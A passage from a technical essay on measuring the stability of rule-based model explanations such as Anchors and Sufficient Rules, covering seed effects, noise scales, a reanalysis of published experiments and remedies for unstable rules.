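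Crossing an edge forces the rule to change only when the edge belongs to one of the rule's conditions. Rule A has two such edges, the upper limits on income and age. If both values were 0.2 below their limits, 46% of copies would fail the rule at ε = 0.1 and 4.5% at ε = 0.01. Crossing an edge on any other feature changes one of the candidate conditions in the search, which may affect the result.

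Tabular Anchors treats copies that cross no edge and keep their prediction just like re-runs of the original, so the whole excess must come from the other copies. For Sufficient Rules, the excess must come from copies that cross a split in the forest.

### What a fixed seed hides

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a checklist for describing explanation methods, recommends fixing the random seed or sampling deterministically so that LIME gives consistent explanations. It adds that the explanations should ideally be almost indistinguishable whatever sample LIME draws. Fixing the seed doesn't achieve this. The bank's applicant would get the same rule every time, but neither the applicant nor the bank would know whether a different seed would have produced another rule.

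In a stability test, using a fixed seed makes D(0) zero by construction, but it doesn't remove the explainer's randomness from D(ε), and this can badly distort the results. Suppose the true re-run disagreement is 0.40 and the noise has no real effect on which rules Anchors prefers. Each observation has five values 0.2 from an edge, none of them in its rules. With the same seed, a copy that crosses no edge repeats the original search exactly and gets the same rule. When a copy does cross an edge, one candidate condition changes and the bandit procedure takes different samples. The two searches soon diverge, as if the copy had been given a new seed.

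| ε | Disagreement with new seeds | Disagreement with one fixed seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.40 | nearly 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

All of the disagreement in the last column is re-run disagreement, which appears only in the copies that cross an edge. The column would look the same for an explainer that is perfectly repeatable but sensitive to noise.

The tester can avoid this problem and keep the test reproducible by setting one master seed at the start and using it to generate a different seed for every call. If a sampling explainer still gives a D(0) of exactly zero, it may be resetting its own seed at each call, and the tester should check this before treating the zero as a good result.

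The explainer may draw random numbers in more than one place. *Explainability Fact Sheets* reports that turning bins back into ordinary values adds a second source of randomness to tabular LIME. The model can be random as well. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* points out that some methods of estimating a model's uncertainty introduce randomness, so explanations of that uncertainty would vary even with a deterministic explainer.

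*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates randomness in model training from randomness in the explainer's sampling by giving each its own seed and varying one while holding the other fixed. A stability test keeps the training seed fixed. For Sufficient Rules, however, the random forest can be either the model being explained or part of the explainer. In the first case, it has to stay fixed, and D(0) should be zero. In the second, the forest stands in for another model, so the tester should also refit it with several seeds and report how often the rule changes. Without refitting, Sufficient Rules gets a D(0) of zero because its random step happened before the test, while Anchors repeats its random step at every call.

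### Reading the curve

Plotting D(ε) against the noise scale shows more than any single value. The horizontal axis should be σ, not ε. The average number of crossings is roughly proportional to σ, so a curve that is nearly straight against σ rises very steeply near zero when plotted against ε, and readers could mistake this for extreme sensitivity to tiny changes.

| Shape of the curve | Most likely reason |
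|---|---|
| High at zero and flat | The explainer's own randomness |
| Low at zero and rising steadily | Copies crossing bin edges or splits, or real changes in what the model uses |
| A jump at the scale where predictions begin to change | Copies crossing the model's decision boundary |
| A step between zero and the smallest scale | Values lying exactly on an edge, or noise in columns that can't hold fractions |

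A high, flat curve doesn't show that the explainer copes well with noise, because the explainer's own randomness already makes the explanations differ so much that noise can add little further difference. The tester may need to reduce that randomness and then repeat the test.

To recognise the third shape, the tester needs the share of copies whose prediction changed at each scale. If the prediction filter has removed those copies, the jump may appear in the number of discarded copies but not in D(ε), so the plot should show both.

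An average curve can also hide differences between observations. It may rise steadily even when the curve for each observation changes abruptly, because the changes occur at different scales, as the formula Φ(−d/σ) suggests. Plotting a few individual curves, including those with the largest excess, will show whether this is happening.

### Why dividing by the size of the change goes wrong

A common alternative to D(ε) is the local Lipschitz ratio, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input. For rules, the disagreement 1 − a(R, R̃) can serve as the numerator. Dividing seems fair, since a large change in the input gives the explanation more reason to change. But if re-runs disagree, the numerator doesn't shrink with the noise. It approaches D(0), while the typical distance in the denominator is σ√p for p features. For small σ, the ratio is therefore roughly

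D(0) / (σ√p)

which grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

The table compares two hypothetical explainers on data with 14 features. The first is unaffected by the noise but has a re-run disagreement of 0.40. The second is deterministic, and its rules change only at thresholds, so its average disagreement is proportional to σ.

| ε | Typical distance | Random explainer: disagreement | Ratio | Deterministic explainer: disagreement | Ratio |
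|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.250 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 1.07 | 0.079 | 0.21 |
| 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 3.38 | 0.025 | 0.21 |

At the standard deviation of 0.00001 that *OpenXAI* uses, the first explainer's ratio would be about 10,700. The input makes no difference to this explainer, but a reader would conclude from this figure that it was extremely sensitive to its input.

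Taking the maximum of the ratio makes the problem worse, because the search can pick a very close neighbour whose explanation differs by chance. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed this search 200 calls per input for most methods and 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. They found that methods which query the model on altered inputs were generally less stable than methods based on gradients. This may well be true, but random sampling inflates LIME's ratio and not those of the gradient methods. They say that the ratio has no single ideal value and use it only to compare methods, and the difference in randomness matters for such comparisons.

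The reliability index from Sengupta and colleagues avoids the division. It equals 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the explanation, and should approach 1 as the disturbance shrinks. For the random explainer in the table, it would stay at 1/1.40, or 0.71, at every scale, which at least shows that something other than the noise is changing the explanation. However, their stability axiom requires the change in the explanation to be at most a constant times the size of the disturbance. This limit is zero when there is no disturbance, so an explainer that gives different explanations when re-run on the same input fails the axiom for any constant.

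A tester who wants a ratio can use the excess instead of D(ε) as the numerator, but reporting the excess and the typical distance separately is usually clearer.

### The full procedure

1. Freeze the model, the reference data, the bin edges and the explainer's settings. For Sufficient Rules, freeze the forest. Clear any rules the explainer has stored from earlier runs.
2. Choose the measure of agreement and the noise scales before seeing any results. Include ε = 0, and use the crossing formula to pick other scales at which the expected share of crossings ranges from a few percent to well over half.
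3. Draw n observations at random from data that the model did not see in training.
4. For each observation, draw m sets of standard normal numbers and multiply them by each σ to make the copies. Check the standard deviation of the result, and apply the chosen treatment to columns that can't hold fractions.
5. Query the model on every copy. Record the share with a changed prediction, then discard these copies and draw replacements until m remain.
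6. Run the explainer m times on each unchanged observation, with a new seed each time.
7. Run it once on every copy, also with new seeds. Record failed runs separately from empty rules.
8. Calculate D(0), D(ε) and the excess for each observation, and record how often a copy fails the rules returned for the original.
9. Average over the observations, and find intervals by resampling whole observations.
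10. Plot D(ε) and the share of changed predictions against σ, and compare the excess with what the failed rules would predict.

The re-runs in step 6 also supply the original rules for every comparison, so the original needs no further run.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the bank runs its explainer 50 times on each of 100 applications at each of four noise scales. The results below are invented. Two rules agree if they are identical. The fourth column gives the share of comparisons in which the copy doesn't meet the conditions of the original's rule, so the explainer can't return that rule for it.

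| ε | D(ε) | Excess, with 95% interval | Copy fails the original's rule | D(ε) expected from these failures alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | | 0% | 0.30 |
| 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.04) | 3% | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.07 (0.04 to 0.10) | 9% | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.28 (0.23 to 0.33) | 26% | 0.48 |

The last column uses the earlier formula with the failure rate as c. For example, at ε = 0.1 the value is 1 − 0.74 × 0.70 = 0.48.

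At the two smaller scales, nearly all the disagreement comes from the explainer's own randomness, so making the explainer less sensitive to its input would barely reduce it. Failed rules account for the little that noise adds. At ε = 0.1, noise adds much more disagreement, 0.28, and failed rules explain only 0.18 of it. The other 0.10 comes from copies that could have kept the original's rule but received a different one more often than re-runs would. The bank should look at these copies first.

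To get the intervals, the bank draws 100 applications with replacement from its 100, keeping all the rules for each application together, and calculates the average excess. It repeats this 2,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results. Resampling individual runs instead would give an interval of 0.26 to 0.30 at ε = 0.1, less than half as wide as it should be.

### What the test costs

With 100 observations, 50 copies and four scales, the test needs 20,000 calls to the explainer. How long this takes depends mostly on the model. Yu and colleagues timed Anchors on three models that predict income from census data:

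| Model | Time per explanation | Time for 20,000 explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 8.51 seconds | 47 hours |
| Neural network | 0.23 seconds | 77 minutes |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.18 seconds | 1 hour |

They set δ, the accepted risk of misjudging a rule's precision, to 0.6. The original Anchors experiments used 0.05, which would require more samples and make the search slower. The calls are independent, so they can run in parallel.

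For Anchors, the tester can also skip every copy that has the same bins and prediction as its original and use the original's re-runs instead. With five features like those in the crossing table, this would cut the total from 20,000 calls to about 11,200. The reduction is smaller with more features, because more copies cross at least one bin edge.

A pilot with two runs on each of 100 unchanged observations gives a first estimate of D(0) in 200 calls, or about 28 minutes for the random forest. If half of the pairs already disagree, the tester should deal with the explainer's randomness before making the other 19,800 calls.

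## What published tests have found

The main published example of this test is Amoukou and Brunel's comparison of Anchors and Sufficient Rules, first posted in 2021. When noise was added to the input, the Sufficient Rules hardly changed, while Anchors returned many different rules for the same observation. The difference is far too large to be chance. But they report a run without noise for only one dataset, and most of the variation in the Anchors rules for that dataset also appeared in that run.

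### Anchors against Sufficient Rules

Amoukou and Brunel used three public datasets: Compas, with 6,167 criminal defendants and their risk of reoffending; Nhanesi, with health survey data; and Attrition, with 1,470 employees. They trained a random forest of 20 trees on three quarters of each dataset. They drew 100 observations from the remaining quarter, made 50 noisy copies of each with ε = 0.1, and counted the distinct rules each method returned.

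| Dataset | Features | Mean number of different rules, Anchors | Mean number of different rules, Sufficient Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 14 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Nhanesi | 17 | 6.83 | 1.1 |
| Attrition | 27 | 14 | 1.13 |

A perfectly stable explainer would score 1. With the noise set to zero, Anchors still returned 7 different rules on average on Compas.

Sufficient Rules were more stable than Anchors without being less accurate. On unseen data, the share of covered observations with the same prediction was 0.95, 0.97 and 0.95 on the three datasets, against 0.92, 0.96 and 0.95 for Anchors. Their coverage was also higher, especially on Compas (0.30 against 0.23) and Nhanesi (0.41 against 0.31). On Attrition, the two methods had nearly the same accuracy and coverage, yet they differed most in how many different rules they produced.

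The paper does not define when two rules count as different. If two rules with the same features and slightly different endpoints counted as one, the comparison would favour Sufficient Rules, whose endpoints can fall at any split in the forest.

In an appendix, Amoukou and Brunel repeat the experiment at ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, with one figure for each scale. The captions describe both figures as the "size distribution" of Anchors and of Sufficient Rules, and name no dataset. Elsewhere in the paper, "size" means the number of features in a rule, so the figures probably plot rule sizes, not the number of different rules. If so, they don't show whether the rules became more stable as the noise shrank. The text gives no average number of different rules at either scale, so a curve of instability against noise would have only two points for Anchors on Compas and one on each of the other datasets.

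### The spread between observations

Beside each mean, the paper gives a "std", and these values can't be standard deviations. An observation and its 50 copies can produce anywhere from 1 to 51 different rules. For counts in that range with mean μ, the standard deviation is at most

√((μ − 1)(51 − μ))

and it reaches this limit only if every count is either 1 or 51.

| Anchors run | Mean | Reported "std" | Largest possible standard deviation | Standard deviation if the reported value is a variance |
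|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 10 | 76 | 19.2 | 8.7 |
| Nhanesi | 6.83 | 139 | 16.0 | 11.8 |
| Attrition | 14 | 58 | 21.9 | 7.6 |
| Compas, no noise | 7 | 70 | 16.2 | 8.4 |

Two of the standard deviations for Sufficient Rules are too small to be possible. Counts are whole numbers, so a mean of 1.5 on Compas requires a standard deviation of at least 0.5, but the paper gives 0.25. On Attrition the minimum is 0.34, but the paper gives 0.13.

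All these values are possible if they are variances. That is a fairly safe inference, since the "std" column in the same paper's table of rule sizes also turned out to contain variances. The paper has other small errors, such as giving the longest Anchors rules as 12 features on Compas and 23 on Attrition in the text, but 11 and 21 in the table.

If the figures are variances, about half the Compas observations had one rule under Sufficient Rules and the other half had two, because no other split gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. On Attrition, the only combination that fits is 88 observations with one rule, 11 with two and one with three. The Nhanesi figures (mean 1.1, variance 1.9) fit only if 99 observations had one rule and one had 15, which gives a mean of 1.14. It is at least as likely that 1.9 is a misprint for 0.19.

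The Anchors results varied much more between observations on Nhanesi than on Attrition. If 80 of the Nhanesi observations had one rule each and the other 20 had about 31 each, the mean and variance would be close to the published ones. Many other distributions would also fit, but all of them must include some observations with very many rules. Few observations would then have close to the average of 6.83 rules.

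On Attrition the instability was more widespread. The number of different rules per employee had a mean of 14 and a variance of 58. By Cantelli's inequality, which limits how many values can lie far below the mean, at most about a quarter of employees can have received the same rule in every run. But more than a third of all the Anchors rules for this dataset were empty, so some employees probably got the empty rule in one run and a longer rule in another. That would happen if the forest predicted "stays" for roughly 95% of the sampled inputs. The empty rule's precision would then be very close to the usual threshold, and whether it passed would depend on the sample for every employee with that prediction.

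### How much of the variation the noise caused

With noise added, Anchors returned nine more rules on Compas than a perfectly stable explainer would. Without noise it returned six more, so the noise added about three. If the variances above are right and the two runs used separate samples of 100 observations, the 95% interval for this difference is roughly 0.6 to 5.4 rules. It would probably be narrower if both runs used the same observations.

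The comparison is also fair only if the zero-noise run explained each observation as many times as the noisy run did. Amoukou and Brunel don't give the number of repetitions. Fewer repetitions in the zero-noise run would have produced fewer rules, so the noise may account for only part of the difference.

For Sufficient Rules, the corresponding figure on Compas is 0.5, assuming that the method returns the same single rule each time it explains the same input with the same forest. Anchors still looks more sensitive to noise after this correction. I would not put much weight on the ratio of three to 0.5, though, because the number of different rules doesn't rise in proportion to the share of copies affected. The paper gives no zero-noise figures for Nhanesi and Attrition, so the 6.83 and 14 rules could come mostly from randomness in the search.

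Changed predictions are another possible cause. The paper doesn't report how often predictions changed, but the results for Sufficient Rules give some indication. Inside a Sufficient Rule's box, the predicted class always has an estimated probability of at least π, normally 0.9. Two classes can't both reach 0.9 at the same point, so a copy with a new prediction must get a new rule. If all 50 copies of an observation got the same Sufficient Rule, they therefore all kept its prediction, provided the experiment recomputed the prediction for each copy.

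On this reasoning, at most 12 of the 100 Attrition observations had a copy with a changed prediction. If both methods explained the same copies, and each of those 12 observations had the maximum of 51 Anchors rules while the others had one each, the mean would be 7, half of what the experiment found. Changed predictions therefore can't be the main reason Anchors was unstable on Attrition. They may have played a larger part on Compas, since half the observations there had a second Sufficient Rule.

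### Where the design favours Sufficient Rules

All three experiments used a random forest as the model. The Sufficient Rules method worked directly from the forest, while Anchors could only query it. To explain a neural network, the Sufficient Rules method would need a forest trained to imitate the network, and the rules would then also depend on how good the imitation was. Amoukou and Brunel present the method as suitable for any model, but their stability experiment tests it only on random forests.

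Whole-number columns may give Sufficient Rules a further advantage. In such columns, many observations lie exactly on one of Anchors' bin edges, whereas a forest normally splits halfway between two values. One of the Sufficient Rules that Amoukou and Brunel found for a bicycle rental service, for instance, applies when the hour is between 5.5 and 6.5. The same noise affects the two kinds of edge very differently:

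| ε | Copies that cross an edge at the value itself | Copies that cross an edge 0.5 away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 5.7% |
| 0.01 | 50% | about 3 in 10 million |
| 0.001 | 50% | practically none |

Anchors has the same problem with a defendant who has no previous offences as with the bank's applicant who has no previous loans, while the forest would treat nearly all of the defendant's copies as having no previous offences. The paper doesn't mention rounding, so this flaw may have inflated the count for Anchors at every noise scale except zero.

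The missing information about units matters a good deal for Attrition, because the public version of the data includes monthly income in dollars and several satisfaction scores from 1 to 4. In the original units, noise at ε = 0.1 would barely change income but would move each score by about a third of a point. After standardisation, it would move both by about a third of a standard deviation.

A prediction can have several sufficient explanations even when the count for Sufficient Rules is low. In another experiment in the paper, on simulated lung cancer data, one patient had five, including smoking with coughing, smoking with fatigue, and coughing with allergy. When a prediction has several explanations, the method scores close to 1 only if it returns the same one for nearly every copy.

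The main result holds despite these limitations. Anchors returned many different rules for nearly identical inputs, and a user would have noticed. The experiment does not show how large the difference would be for another kind of model, or with noise suited to the columns.

### Re-runs of LORE and Anchors

Guidotti and colleagues introduced LORE in 2018 and included a re-run test that supports the finding that Anchors' explanations vary even when no noise is added to the input. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity of the features over ten runs on the German credit, Compas and Adult (census income) datasets.

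| Explained model | German credit: LORE, Anchors | Compas: LORE, Anchors | Adult: LORE, Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.69, 0.53 | 0.83, 0.79 | 0.81, 0.65 |
| Support vector machine | 0.82, 0.32 | 0.71, 0.70 | 0.87, 0.67 |

LORE was also ahead for the third type of model, a random forest, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the data.

The Compas results roughly agree with the seven rules that Amoukou and Brunel counted on their version of that dataset. An average similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 means that the rules mostly used the same features, and seven different rules in a long series of runs can easily share most of their features. The agreement is only rough because the two experiments used different models and sets of columns. But together they make it unlikely that Anchors gives different rules when re-run only because of one particular forest or program.

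Guidotti and colleagues call this property stability, but their table contains no evidence about sensitivity to the input.

### Real neighbours and re-runs compared

Four years later, much of the same group measured both properties in *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2022). The paper presents LOREsa, a successor to LORE that combines several local decision trees. It compares LOREsa with other explainers on a range of mostly tabular datasets, explaining random forests, support vector machines and two kinds of neural network.

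They turned each explanation into a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every feature it used. For the first measure, they compared the explanation e of an input x with the explanations eᵢ of its five nearest real neighbours xᵢ, and took the largest ratio:

neighbour instability = max ‖eᵢ − e‖ / ‖xᵢ − x‖

For the second, they explained the same input five times and took the largest difference between any two results:

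re-run instability = max ‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖

Lower values are better on both. The table gives averages over all datasets and models.

| Explainer | Features used | Neighbour instability | Re-run instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOREsa | 4.0 | 0.073 | 0.107 |
| LORE | 4.9 | 0.123 | 0.259 |
| Anchors | 5.0 | 0.174 | 0.651 |
| SHAP | 6.1 | 0.608 | 0.017 |
| MAPLE | 29.0 | 0.651 | deterministic |
| LIME | 9.7 | 0.787 | 0.159 |
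| BRL | 2.0 | 0.889 | deterministic |

(BRL explains a model with a list of rules, and MAPLE with a linear model for which a random forest selects the data.)

Anchors is far more stable than LIME on the first measure and far less stable on the second. Part of the reason is that only the first measure divides by the distance between inputs. Guidotti and colleagues warn that the two columns are therefore not on the same scale, and Anchors' 0.651 can't be set against its own 0.174. The distance cancels, however, when one explainer's ratio of the two scores is compared with another's, because all the explainers faced the same neighbours. For LIME, neighbour instability is 4.9 times re-run instability, and for Anchors it is 0.27 times. Relative to its own random variation, LIME's explanation thus changed about 18 times as much between neighbours as Anchors' did. (This is approximate, since it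 uses ratios of averages.)

This is plausible given how the two explainers work. LIME fits a linear model to thousands of samples around the input. Two runs on the same input produce similar models, so the list of about ten features it reports changes little. The samples around a neighbour are different, so the last few features on the list can easily change. Anchors shows the opposite pattern because moving to a neighbour in the same bins usually leaves its search problem unchanged, while near-ties between candidate rules can make two searches on the same input return different rules.

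Anchors' neighbour score must also include some of this randomness, since each neighbour got its own search. It is hard to say how much without the distances, because the score divides disagreement by distance. If the neighbours were far enough apart, even a large disagreement between re-runs would produce a small score.

Both measures also take a maximum, which penalizes an explainer that is only occasionally erratic. If one run in ten gives an odd result, a set of five runs will include a disagreement about 41% of the time, while the average disagreement rate between pairs of runs is 18%.

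BRL used only two features on average but had the worst neighbour score, so the length of the explanations does not account well for the first column, even though LIME's longer lists have more places to differ. BRL and MAPLE are the two deterministic explainers, so they would score perfectly in any test that only repeats the same input. SHAP comes close to a perfect score in such a test, partly because Guidotti and colleagues gave it a single reference point to compare inputs with. They note that this setting can greatly limit its variation and that other reference points could lead to other explanations.

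LOREsa has the lowest neighbour instability in the table, but its rules were less reliable, with an average precision of 0.77 against 0.99 for LORE and 0.91 for Anchors. Its coverage was much higher, at 0.74 against 0.49 for LORE and 0.28 for Anchors, and a broad rule is more likely to suit a neighbour as well. These figures are only roughly comparable because each method calculated precision and coverage on its own artificial inputs. A variant of LOREsa that trained one final tree instead of merging several had a precision of 0.998 and was nearly as stable, with instability of 0.083 for neighbours and 0.107 for re-runs, so stability evidently doesn't have to reduce precision as much as it did in LOREsa.

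The neighbour test gives weaker evidence about small changes than Amoukou and Brunel's test with noisy copies. A record's five nearest neighbours may be far from it, and the formula can also include neighbours with a different prediction. But unlike Sufficient Rules, LOREsa had no privileged access to the models it explained.

### Noise in the explainer's data

Several other experiments add noise to the data that the explainer learns from and leave the explained input unchanged. In an early one, *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) tested an explainer called ROPE on a synthetic dataset of 5,000 points. It kept the model fixed, added Gaussian noise to every point and built a second explanation from the noisy data. The noise was N(0, 0.2), where 0.2 could again be a standard deviation or a variance. ROPE's two explanations were 18% to 21% more similar in structure than those of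 LIME, SHAP and MUSE, an explainer that returns sets of rules.

Smith and Zaiane (2026), in *Enhancing Stability in Rule-Based Post-Hoc Explanations*, argue that research on instability has focused too much on random changes to the explained sample. They study the effect of instability in the data used to generate those changes. On seven datasets and two types of model, their modified training procedure made BARBE, a rule-based explainer, much more stable. The best version was also more stable than LORE and S-LIME, a variant of LIME designed for stability.

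The regional explanations of Chen and colleagues are further from local rules because each region covers many inputs. Their method learns a region of inputs that goes with a type of prediction, such as a high probability of default. To test it, they kept a neural network fixed, added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to the explainer's training inputs, and retrained the explainer. On Mushroom, a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, the new input and output regions overlapped almost completely with the originals, and the selected features hardly changed. On German credit, a second credit dataset, and a dataset of phishing websites, the overlaps fluctuated moderately but stayed high.

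These overlaps are hard to interpret without a baseline, because two regions that each cover 90% of the data must have an overlap of at least 0.8, even if they leave out entirely different people. The Mushroom result is also hard to interpret because all the columns in that dataset are categorical, such as odour and cap colour, and adding Gaussian noise to a category has no clear meaning.

For the bank, tests of this second kind would show whether an applicant's rule depends on which past applications the explainer learned from. This matters for Anchors too, because new reference data can move its bin edges and change the rows it samples. But an explainer can pass such a test and still give the applicant a different rule after a two-euro correction. To test input stability, someone would also have to run the same explainers on noisy copies of the inputs.

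### The record up to 2026

As of December 2026, no replication of Amoukou and Brunel's experiment with Anchors appears to have been published. The closest later work is Guidotti and colleagues' neighbour test, which includes Anchors but not Gaussian copies or Sufficient Rules. A small replication would answer most of the open questions. It could use the same three datasets, which are public, and add a second model that isn't a forest, a zero-noise run on each dataset and a count of changed predictions.

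| Study | What changed | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidotti and colleagues, 2018 | Nothing (10 re-runs) | Jaccard similarity of features, higher is better | LORE 0.69 to 0.87, Anchors 0.32 to 0.79 (neural networks and support vector machines) |
| *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, 2020 | The explainer's data (Gaussian noise) | Similarity of structure | ROPE 18% to 21% higher than LIME, SHAP and MUSE |
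| Amoukou and Brunel, 2021 | The input (50 copies, ε = 0.1) | Number of different rules, lower is better | Anchors 10, 6.83 and 14; Sufficient Rules 1.5, 1.1 and 1.13 |
| Amoukou and Brunel, 2021 | Nothing (ε = 0, Compas only) | Number of different rules, lower is better | Anchors 7 |
| Guidotti and colleagues, 2022 | The input (5 nearest real records) | Largest change in features divided by distance, lower is better | Anchors 0.174, LORE 0.123, LOREsa 0.073 |
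| Guidotti and colleagues, 2022 | Nothing (5 re-runs) | Largest change in features, lower is better | Anchors 0.651, LORE 0.259, LOREsa 0.107 |
| Smith and Zaiane, 2026 | The data used to generate the explainer's samples | Stability metrics | Modified BARBE more stable than LORE and S-LIME |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | The explainer's training inputs (Gaussian noise) | Overlap of regions, share of features that differ | Almost no change on Mushroom, moderate fluctuation on three other datasets |

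## Finding the cause of an unstable rule and choosing a remedy

A rule can be unstable for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, drawing more samples helps when the explainer has misjudged a rule's precision, but not when two rules are equally good.

| Cause | Sign in the test results | Check that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | High re-run disagreement, with estimated precisions close to the threshold | On one large new sample, some of the competing rules turn out worse than others |
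| Bin edges | Nearly all the excess comes from copies that cross an edge | When the tester moves the edges, the point where the rule changes moves too |
| Closeness to a decision boundary | Long rules, and many copies with a changed prediction | Predictions around the input stay mixed even in a very small neighbourhood |
| Unrealistic sampling distribution | Rules are much less precise on real records than the explainer reports | Realistic samples lead to different rules or better agreement |
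| Several equally good explanations | The same few rules keep coming back | On one large new sample, all of them pass with similar coverage |

More than one cause can affect the same applicant, so the tester should change one thing at a time and repeat the test after each change.

### Sampling error

Suppose that 50 runs on one applicant gave Rule A 40 times and Rule B 10 times. For each rule, the tester draws 10,000 new inputs that satisfy it, using the explainer's own sampling distribution, and queries the model on them. The standard error of each precision is then about 0.002, compared with 0.02 for a batch of 100. With a threshold of 0.95, the results might look like one of these rows:

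| Rule A: precision, coverage | Rule B: precision, coverage | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.20 | 0.93, 0.20 | Rule B passed by luck |
| 0.97, 0.20 | 0.97, 0.12 | Both rules are valid, but the search sometimes missed the better one |
| 0.97, 0.20 | 0.97, 0.20 | The rules are equally good |

More samples remove the cause in the first case. In the second case, a wider beam may also help, because a narrow beam can drop the candidate that leads to Rule A. Neither change helps in the third case.

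The number of samples needed depends on how close a rule's precision is to the threshold. If the precision differs from the 0.95 threshold by g, the search needs roughly 0.19/g² samples to tell the two apart. That is 475 samples for a difference of 0.02, 1,900 for 0.01 and 190,000 for 0.001. In the bank's 1,000 past applications, both rules had a precision of exactly 0.95, so the search could not settle whether they pass, however many samples it drew. A threshold of 0.93 would solve the problem for this applicant, but it would bring other applicants' rules close to the threshold.

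In Anchors, a stricter confidence level requires fairly few extra samples, because the number needed grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/δ. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 increases the number of samples by about half. Reducing the tolerance γ from 0.1 to 0.01, however, can multiply the samples for nearly tied candidates by 100, and an explanation that took 8.5 seconds could then take 14 minutes.

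Raising the precision threshold τ can leave some inputs without a rule. In *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes*, Pasquato, Trevisan and colleagues (2023) used Anchors to explain a model's predictions about which star clusters contain an intermediate-mass black hole. They note that sometimes no rule meets the chosen requirements.

Some explainers set the number of samples separately for each input. *S-LIME* uses a hypothesis test to estimate how many samples would make the explanation repeatable. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) calculates the number from the width of the uncertainty interval that the user will accept. This number ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the lowest level of certainty and from 200 to 20,000 at higher levels, so a fixed number would be too large for some inputs and too small for others. Its versions of LIME and SHAP were on average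 53% more stable than the originals, although one of them showed no clear gain on German credit data. Both methods produce feature scores, but the same approach would suit a rule search.

### Bin edges

To find out whether a bin edge is responsible, the tester can vary one feature and hold the others fixed. For the bank's applicant, the tester could explain the prediction at incomes from €1,400 to €1,600 in steps of €10, with ten runs at each step, and record the most common rule at each income. The 210 explanations would take about half an hour for a random forest. If the most common rule changes at €1,500, the tester moves that edge to €1,560 and repeats the series. If the change also moves to €1,560, the bins are causing it, but if it stays near €1,500, the model's behaviour probably changes there.

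Moving an edge away from one applicant's income doesn't solve the problem, because the edge is then close to someone else's. Using fewer edges makes rules more stable. For a normally distributed feature and noise at ε = 0.01, about 3% of copies cross an edge if the only edge is the median, 8% with quartiles and 22% with ten equal groups. However, wide bins can mix inputs with different predictions, and the search may then need more conditions to reach the threshold.

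A better choice is to place the bin edges where the model's output changes. The tester can fit a small decision tree to the model's predictions and use its splits as the edges. Inputs will still cross edges, but more of the resulting rule changes will reflect the model's behavior. A single tree is sensitive to its training data, so the tester should fit it once and keep it fixed. For whole-number columns, placing edges halfway between possible values keeps values from lying exactly on an edge, with no drawback.

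### Closeness to a decision boundary

A model score near 0.5 suggests that an input is close to the decision boundary, but for tabular Anchors, the mix of predictions within the input's bins matters more than its exact distance from the boundary. The tester can draw 1,000 inputs that fall in the same bins as the applicant on every feature. If 700 of them get "refuse", even a rule that uses every feature has a precision of only 0.70.

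This figure can arise because the bins are too wide or because the decision boundary runs very close to the applicant. To tell which, the tester repeats the draw in smaller and smaller neighbourhoods. If the share of refusals soon rises to nearly 1, finer bins would help. If it stays near 0.70 at the scale of ordinary recording errors, the prediction itself is fragile, and changing the explainer will not fix that. An explainer that smoothed over the boundary would hide the important fact that the decision was borderline. It would be more useful to tell the applicant this, and which small change would reverse the decision.

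### An unrealistic sampling distribution

An explainer can accurately estimate a rule's precision on artificial inputs, yet that estimate can be wrong for real applicants. Suppose Anchors estimates a precision of 0.95 for Rule A, but the model refuses only 176 of the 200 real applicants who satisfy the rule, a precision of 0.88. The standard error of the 0.88 figure is about 0.02, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The artificial inputs probably differ from real applications in some way that affects the model's decisions.

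Such inputs can also make rules less stable. The model's predictions for impossible applicants, such as a 24-year-old with thirty years in the same job, may be erratic. The explainer may then add conditions to exclude these applicants, and the conditions it adds depend on which of them it happened to sample. Amoukou and Brunel argue that Anchors can find accurate rules with high coverage, but that this kind of sampling makes the rules longer than necessary.

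Smith and Zaiane address the problem in BARBE by drawing the artificial inputs from a multivariate normal distribution, which preserves the correlations between features. They also balance the classes in the explainer's training data and try clustering the data to make the explanations more local. The version they compared with LORE and S-LIME used correlated sampling and class balancing.

If impossible combinations made the rule unstable, correlated sampling removes the cause. But a normal distribution can't represent categories or firm limits, so some unrealistic inputs will remain.

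Balancing helps when one prediction is rare. If a model refuses only 4% of applications, a sample of 1,000 contains about 40 refusals, and a rule learned from so few cases will vary from sample to sample. However, precision measured on balanced data can be far too high. Suppose a rule for predicting refusal covers 30 of the 40 refusals and 30 of the 960 grants. Its true precision is 0.50. After balancing to 500 refusals and 500 grants, the same rule covers about 375 refusals and 16 grants, so its precision appears to be 0.96. The tester should therefore measure precision again on the original data.

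### Several equally good explanations

In Amoukou and Brunel's example of two neighbouring half-moon points, X1 with Z1 and X2 with Z1 are both sufficient, because either coordinate shows which moon a point belongs to.

If an explainer picks one of these sets at random in each run, D(0) is 0.5 no matter how many samples it draws, and small noise does not increase it. The explainer looks very unstable, even though every rule it returns is precise and uses only relevant features.

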